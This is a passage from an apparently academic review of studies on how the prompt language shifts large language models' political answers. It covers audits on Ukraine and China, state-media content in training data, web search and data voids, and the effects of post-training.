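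The probabilities also depended on the format. In Russian, the original Gemma gave 35% to the position that Ukrainians are a distinct nation when it had to rank arguments first, and 75% when it answered conversationally. Its longer answer stated that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger, so the 35% contradicted its own reasoning. An audit that used only one format would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it used.

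### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying attitude get the same score whichever group they belong to or version they take. Without it, a difference in scores may come from the questionnaire rather than from a difference in attitude. For example, if the Spanish version of a statement about welfare uses a harsher word than the English one, a model could disagree with it more often in Spanish even if its attitude to welfare is the same in both languages.

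Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French to test whether the model further to the left in English, out of any two, is also further to the left in another language. Of the ten possible pairs, four or five on each axis reversed order between English and either Spanish or French. In English, GPT-3.5 was economically to the left of Mistral Large by 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but in Spanish it was to the right by 3.1 points. Other reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for instance, were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English.

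To find out how much the official Spanish and French translations of the questionnaire mattered, the researchers replaced them with machine translations of the English version. Of the 13 shifts that didn't depend on a few statements, 12 remained, so the official translations weren't the main cause.

Rewording the statements within each language had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right economically in Spanish than in English, but this difference disappeared with the new wording. The number of models with a clear economic shift to the left in Spanish rose from one (Mistral Large) to four of the five. Results on a second political test, from the website IDRlabs, also differed between languages, but for partly different models and sometimes in the other direction.

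These results support the claim that language affects political scores, but they undermine most claims about how it does so. A researcher who used one wording of one test could report that Spanish moves GPT-3.5 to the right, and another could report no effect, without either making a mistake. Leaving out any one pair of statements barely changed Chupilkin's pattern, but that is a weaker check than rewriting all the statements or using a different set.

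Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass test to seven open-weight models in 14 languages, using 11 versions of the request that accompanied each statement. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages. In the larger version of Aya Expanse, 53 of the 91 pairs of languages differed significantly on the social axis, compared with 28 in the smaller version, even though the larger model's scores were closer together across languages. The larger model's answers varied less from one version of the request to another, so even a small gap between languages could be statistically significant. The number of significant differences is therefore a poor guide to their size.

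In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages and also assigned the models different nationalities. Changing the language spread the scores about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality did. If a model treated the prompt language only as a clue about where the user comes from, naming a nationality outright should have had at least as much effect. However, the study used machine translations, whose errors would add to the spread between languages but not to the spread between nationalities. It also assigned the nationality to the model, which is different from telling the model the user's nationality.

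### Small differences between Western European languages

Weeber and colleagues excluded unstable answers more carefully than most. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. Of 15 models, they kept only the six that answered consistently enough when the wording changed. The six models' overall left-right lean did not differ significantly between English and German, French, Spanish or Italian. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

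A model may give similar answers across languages because it has one shared set of opinions, or because it learned separate but similar opinions in each language. To test this, Weeber and colleagues trained two models to prefer either left-wing or right-wing answers, using only English statements from party manifestos. The answers moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages, which suggests shared opinions, since separate ones should have moved only in English. The exception was the welfare state, where right-wing training left significant differences between languages in one of the models.

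This experiment shows that political training in one language can carry over to others. It also weakens the explanation that a shift occurs because the developer neglected the other languages during post-training, at least for languages as closely connected as these. Weeber and colleagues caution that languages such as Chinese and Arabic might behave differently.

Weeber and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who found clear shifts between three of the same languages. Part of the explanation is that shifts in different models can cancel out. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, the economic shift from English to Spanish ranged from 1.7 points to the left to 2.1 points to the right, but the average across the five models was only 0.05 points. This can't be the whole explanation, since Weeber and colleagues also found few differences within individual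 models. The two studies also used different statements and models, and Weeber and colleagues had excluded the models most sensitive to wording.

Language also made little difference to the sources that chatbots cited on the war in Ukraine. Maristany de las Casas (2025) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian for *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources linked to the Russian state. These sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in both Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in both French and German, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wording of the question mattered more, as such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian claim.

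The audit measured citations, not opinions, and it didn't include Russian or Ukrainian. Chatbots with web search can use the same sources whatever the user's language, which may partly explain the similarity. The Russian sources cited in Spanish and Italian answers were mostly in English. ChatGPT cited the same English RT article, reposted on an Azerbaijani website, when asked the same question in Italian, Spanish and German.

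### What separates large shifts from null results

The largest shifts appear when two languages belong to publics with opposing accounts of the same dispute. The war in Ukraine produced a 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian, but little difference in citations between five Western European languages, whose newspapers mostly agree that Russia invaded Ukraine. Lim and Röttger's results also fit this explanation, since American and Chinese media disagree sharply about China's government. But separate media don't guarantee a reversal, since none of the seven models that Alali and colleagues tested in translation took Russia's side on the 2022 invasion when asked in Russian.

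The size of the shift also depends on the model. In the main test by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift, while GPT-3.5 moved by almost 5 points between English and French. DeepSeek adopted Kremlin terms in Russian on questions where the Western chatbots did not. Some of these differences exist even when all the prompts are in English. In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) gave several models neutral English statements about events in the war and found that each had its own stable lean towards Russian or Ukrainian accounts.

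These influences can't be ranked precisely because the audits use different instruments. Differences of 25 points in Chupilkin's balance, 2 points on the Political Compass and 36 points in Lim and Röttger's texts have no common unit. Comparisons within a single audit give stronger evidence because the method stays the same and only the issue, language or model changes.

Prediction 5 is that the shift is smaller where the model already holds a firm position. Reversals do seem to be rarer on such questions. In Alali and colleagues' audit, all seven models gave the same answer to the three English wordings of the question about the 2022 invasion, and none changed sides in another language. On Kashmir, most of the models gave inconsistent answers even in English, and all seven changed their answer under at least one of the methods tested. But a position that is firm in English can evidently be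 weak in another language, since GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in all three English wordings of the question about the Aegean islands and supported Turkey when asked in Turkish.

A firm position may also keep a model on the same side while the strength of its answers varies. Chupilkin's three models supported Ukraine in every language, but the strength of that support varied more than twofold. Counting reversals is not a fair test of the prediction, because the prediction is about the size of the shift. For a better test using Chupilkin's data, researchers could measure how firmly each model answers each statement in English, using several wordings, and then check whether the firmest answers change least in the other 111 languages.

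## Studies of training data as the source of the shift

The audits show which way a model's answers shift when the prompt language changes, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have to trace texts from their publishers to the training data and then to the model's answers.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used six linked studies, five of them about China, to examine training data as the source of the shift. China's Publicity Department scripts some newspaper articles, which gives researchers identifiable wording to search for. The team concedes that no single study is decisive, but argues that state control of the media best explains the results of all six.

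### State-written text in a web corpus

The first study compared nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models, with two collections of what the researchers call state-coordinated media. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A web page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants reviewed sampled pairs just above the matching threshold and judged 86% and 95% of them to involve copying.

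About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. That is roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among pages about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official domains would miss most of this text. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, and a critic of the government may also quote its slogans, so a match doesn't mean that a whole page is propaganda.

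CulturaX is also not the training set of ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers don't publish theirs. The second study therefore looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it closely reproduced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

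The models had probably seen the state phrases in training, rather than guessing the endings from the formulaic style of official language. In CulturaX, only 6% of the state phrases had a single recorded ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. However, a model can memorize a slogan without endorsing it, and neither study tested how the text affects a model's opinions.

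### Adding scripted news to a model

The third study did test this, by changing a model's training data. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, using Chinese documents. One version received news scripted by the government. Another received unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted news by broad topic, year and length. A third received ordinary Chinese web pages. These versions and the original model then went through the same post-training in English.

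The researchers asked all the versions 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each version's answers about half the time. It chose the answers of a version trained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

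Some answers reversed after the model was trained on scripted news. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is. After training on 64,000 examples, the model said that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on ordinary web pages still called China autocratic.

This is the strongest causal evidence about the shift, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and kept the questions and the post-training the same. It also weakens the rival explanation that a model adapts to the kind of user a language suggests, since the original and retrained models both received Chinese prompts and so had the same clue about who was asking. The comparison with unscripted news shows that the result doesn't come merely from training on more Chinese text, or more Chinese journalism.

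The experiment is less informative about the size of the effect in the models people use. Llama 2 is small and dates from 2023, although a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. The researchers also added the scripted news at the end of pretraining, and what models learn last tends to influence them more. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. Adding text also doesn't show what removing it would do, and nobody has trained a large commercial model without state media to see whether its Chinese and English answers would then agree.

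An 80% win rate measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. Small improvements in tone on most questions would produce the same figure as a complete change of view. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again raised favourability the most. The questions came with no document, so the model had to answer from memory, whereas Smirnov's prompts supplied a statement to analyse. A document might weaken the influence of training, or the model might interpret the document according to what it learned in training.

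### Commercial models in Chinese and other languages

If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the prompt language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. With an LLM as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

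Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This is consistent with the models having absorbed the Chinese government's view of the world, and not just a habit of praising whichever country a question mentions. But a model could also produce this pattern by inferring that its user was Chinese and what such a user thinks of Russia.

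The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same lean. It also classified a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT. Half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were for information or an opinion. Another 18% were for proofreading, translation or summaries, which is the use closest to Smirnov's experiment.

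For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so one government's control of the press can affect much of what people publish in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. The lower a country's press freedom, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or the English ones were slightly more favourable.

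Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online. Weak command of a language might make a model's answers vaguer and so less critical. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the answers aren't generally more positive in those languages. The study includes Ukrainian but not Russian, so it doesn't cover Smirnov's Russian answers.

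The team has since repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies and posted the results on a website. According to the site's *Model Audit* page, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The *Cross-National Audit* page reports the same relationship with press freedom, and the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, calls the pattern for GPT-5.5 "unmistakable". Developers have evidently not corrected the shift since GPT-3.5.

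The new figures aren't fully comparable with the old ones. The website leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 23.8% of those in the Chinese audit. On the *Memorization Evidence* page, newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases than older ones did. But only the newer models were instructed to continue the text without commentary, which may explain some of the increase. The team repeated other studies with 2026 models, but not the pretraining experiment.

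### How text in one language mainly affects answers in that language

When a model trains on Chinese newspapers, it learns which continuations follow particular Chinese words. A Chinese question about the National People's Congress shares many tokens with those articles, while the English version shares almost none. The simplest explanation for the shift with prompt language is therefore that a prompt resembles training texts in its own language more than those in other languages.

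The pretraining experiment supports this. Waight and colleagues trained the model on news in simplified Chinese and then asked it about China in other languages. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also their order by number of tokens shared with simplified Chinese. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) had similarly found that models answer factual questions more consistently across languages whose vocabularies overlap.

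Shared tokens can't be the whole mechanism, because English answers also became somewhat more favourable. Research on models' internals suggests that they store some information separately by language and share some across languages. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) identified parameters that matter mainly for one language or a family of related languages. Disabling them damaged the model's command of those languages. If training on Chinese text changes such parameters, the effect will show up mostly in Chinese.

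Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, prompted Llama 2 in other languages and checked at each layer which word the model was closest to producing. In the middle layers it was often the English word for the right answer, and the word in the required language overtook it only in the last layers. English thus seems to work as an internal pivot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found much the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, with separate circuits for producing the word in each.

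The effects of political training seem to spread more easily from English than from Chinese. When Weeber and colleagues trained models on English manifestos, the models' answers shifted by similar amounts in five languages, whereas training on scripted news in Chinese had its largest effect on answers in Chinese. What a model learns in its pivot language may carry over to other languages more than what it learns elsewhere. This is only a hypothesis, because Weeber and colleagues' five languages share an alphabet and many words, and the two teams trained their models in different ways.

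The 25-point gap Chupilkin found between Russian and Ukrainian is harder to explain. The two languages use nearly the same alphabet and share many words, so text in one should affect answers in the other, much as simplified Chinese affected Japanese. Either a model separates even closely related languages quite well, or the language works partly as a clue about the user. Researchers could find out by repeating the pretraining experiment with Russian state news and testing the model in Ukrainian.

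### State media in other languages

China might be an exception because its government scripts so much news. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended the search for state media to 114 languages. They collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets.

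State media's share of web pages is largest in some languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). About three-fifths of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian come from government-controlled outlets. In Norwegian Nynorsk the share is 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters, so a large share of state media doesn't imply a large share of propaganda.

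The share is 1.0% for Russian and only 0.2% for Chinese, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. Only 12% of that copied text was on known government or news sites, so a count limited to such sites would also have found about 0.2%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the teams used different web collections and lists of sites, but it suggests that the Russian figure also misses text that other websites copied from state media.

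State media make up a small and shrinking part of the English web data, 0.19% of pages in 2025. But government-controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers, who began blocking the programs that collect web pages. The figures depend on how outlets are classified, and with labels from 2022 instead of 2025, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

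Li and colleagues also compared state media from Russia and Ukraine. The two sides covered many of the same topics in their own languages, but described Crimea in opposing ways. Russian outlets wrote in English that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia annexed it. Prediction 2 requires this disagreement between languages if answers are to shift towards the local media. The English-language material was much less balanced, with about 216,000 Russian articles and 4,000 Ukrainian ones. An English prompt therefore does not guarantee an answer free from the influence of Russian state media.

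### What a model looks up while answering

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a shift between languages may come from the pages they find, even if training gave the model no lean. The two causes need different remedies, because a developer can change a search engine's sources in a day but has to retrain a model to change what it learned.

Li and colleagues tested how state media articles affect models' answers to 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, received articles with each question and had to choose which country the territory belongs to. In one condition, the articles came only from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian came with Russian articles. In the other, they came from all the countries that claimed the territory.

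One-sided articles pushed answers towards the claims of the country that published them. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English and written for foreigners, even though the question was in another language. Governments may argue their case harder to foreign readers, or English sources may influence the models more, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Using articles from all the claimants made every model more consistent across languages. This fits Prediction 3, that supplying opposing frames together shrinks the shift, but questions in different languages also drew on the same pool of articles. The answers may therefore have agreed because the models were given similar material, whether or not the arguments balanced each other. The mixed articles also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact,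 so consistency across languages does not show that the answers were accurate.

Search can also mislead chatbots when a topic has little reliable coverage. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. It suggested that the network was "grooming" LLMs by flooding the web with text for them to take in. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) proposed a more mundane explanation based on data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up whatever else exists.

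The researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin claims, several times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 were replies to prompts the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia.

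These results suggest that ordinary users will seldom see such claims, but they don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations. The best way to groom a chatbot would be to write about topics that nobody else covers, so both accounts predict citations on obscure subjects. The study also tested chatbots connected to search engines, so it provides little evidence on whether the same websites influenced their training. All the prompts were in English, but data voids are probably more common in languages with fewer independent newspapers. For example, there were almost no Turkish reports on the airstrikes that Steinert and Kazenwadel studied. A chatbot could then repeat state claims in one language and not in another simply because of what its search found.

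Researchers can separate the effects of training from those of web search by asking the same questions with search switched off, and then again with the same documents supplied in every language. If the answers still differ between languages in both conditions, the difference must come from the model or from the language of the prompt. The pretraining experiment on Llama 2 involved no search, so its results reflect only what the model learned in training.

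### Whether this counts as framing

The Publicity Department's influence on a chatbot's answers resembles frame building. Officials influence what journalists write, newspapers repeat it, and other websites copy it. This repetition in the training data could make some considerations chronically accessible to the model. Censorship also contributes by removing criticism that the model might otherwise have learned in Chinese.

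The comparison with a reader has limits. Someone who reads a state newspaper usually knows who publishes it and can discount its claims. A model in pretraining learns to predict the text whether or not it is honest, and much of the scripted material reaches it through websites that don't name the original source. Readers also choose their newspapers and argue about them with friends, and they already hold opinions that a frame can influence, while a corpus has none.

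More seriously, a model could produce the shift without weighing any considerations. Suppose that 70% of Chinese passages about the National People's Congress call it democratic and 20% of English passages do. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would call it democratic at the same rates in each language. The expectancy-value formula could be fitted to its answers with suitable weights, but those weights would not correspond to anything that happened in the model.

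In the pretraining experiment, scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar subjects. Waight and colleagues suggest that consistent phrasing makes material easier for a model to pick up. This suggests that the model learned associations between words. But the effect also appeared in English, where a model can't copy Chinese phrases, so it must have learned something more general than wording.

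A better test would describe a fictional country's parliament in both languages, with the same powers and election method as China's but no familiar names or slogans. If the model had learned to give stability more weight than party competition when working in Chinese, its assessment of the parliament should still be more favorable in Chinese. If it had only learned what usually follows the words "National People's Congress", the difference should mostly disappear.

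None of the six studies analysed frames directly, since the judges only chose the more favourable answer, but the printed examples show several kinds of change. The original Llama model said local elections are fair "to a certain extent". The model trained on scripted news dropped this qualification and stressed that the government severely punishes misconduct, which is a change of emphasis. The reversal on whether China is an autocracy looks more like a change of belief, which would count as persuasion in framing theory.

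### What post-training adds

Pretraining data can't explain every difference between models, since developers draw on much the same web. In the website's *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was by far the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. The gap between its answers in the two languages was small only because its English answers were already so favourable. Its developer's choices about data or post-training probably matter more here than the language of the web pages.

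Waight and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 provide more direct evidence about post-training. In the main experiment, almost all the post-training examples were in English. When the researchers translated the same examples into Chinese, scripted news had a smaller effect on the Chinese answers. Post-training in a language can thus weaken the influence of that language's press, even when the examples have nothing to do with politics. If developers do most of their post-training in English, local media may keep more of their influence on answers in other languages. Weeber and colleagues' results suggest that the language of post-training matters less among Western European languages.

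In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined pretraining and post-training data in English. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the pretraining data of three open models, by ratios of 1.7 to 2.6 to 1. In the post-training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the three with all its stages open to inspection, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5 to 1, although fewer of the documents were political. OLMo 3's positions on eight policy issues had the same direction before and after post-training, and their correlation with the positions in the data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96. Post-training seems to have strengthened a lean that was already there. But the study covered only eight issues, its correlations don't establish that the data caused the answers, and it didn't compare languages.

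Developers can also intervene before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda, grouped the remaining Russian documents by topic, and deleted the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. Deleting whole topics removes independent Russian journalism about the war along with the propaganda. The model might then know less in Russian about the invasion and rely instead on what it learned in other languages.

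Nobody has yet used this model to test whether such filtering narrows the gap between Russian and Ukrainian answers. A good experiment would be to train two copies of a multilingual model, one with the deleted documents and one without, and give both the same post-training. Comparing how each copy analyses the same statement in both languages, before and after post-training, would show how much of the shift comes from each stage.
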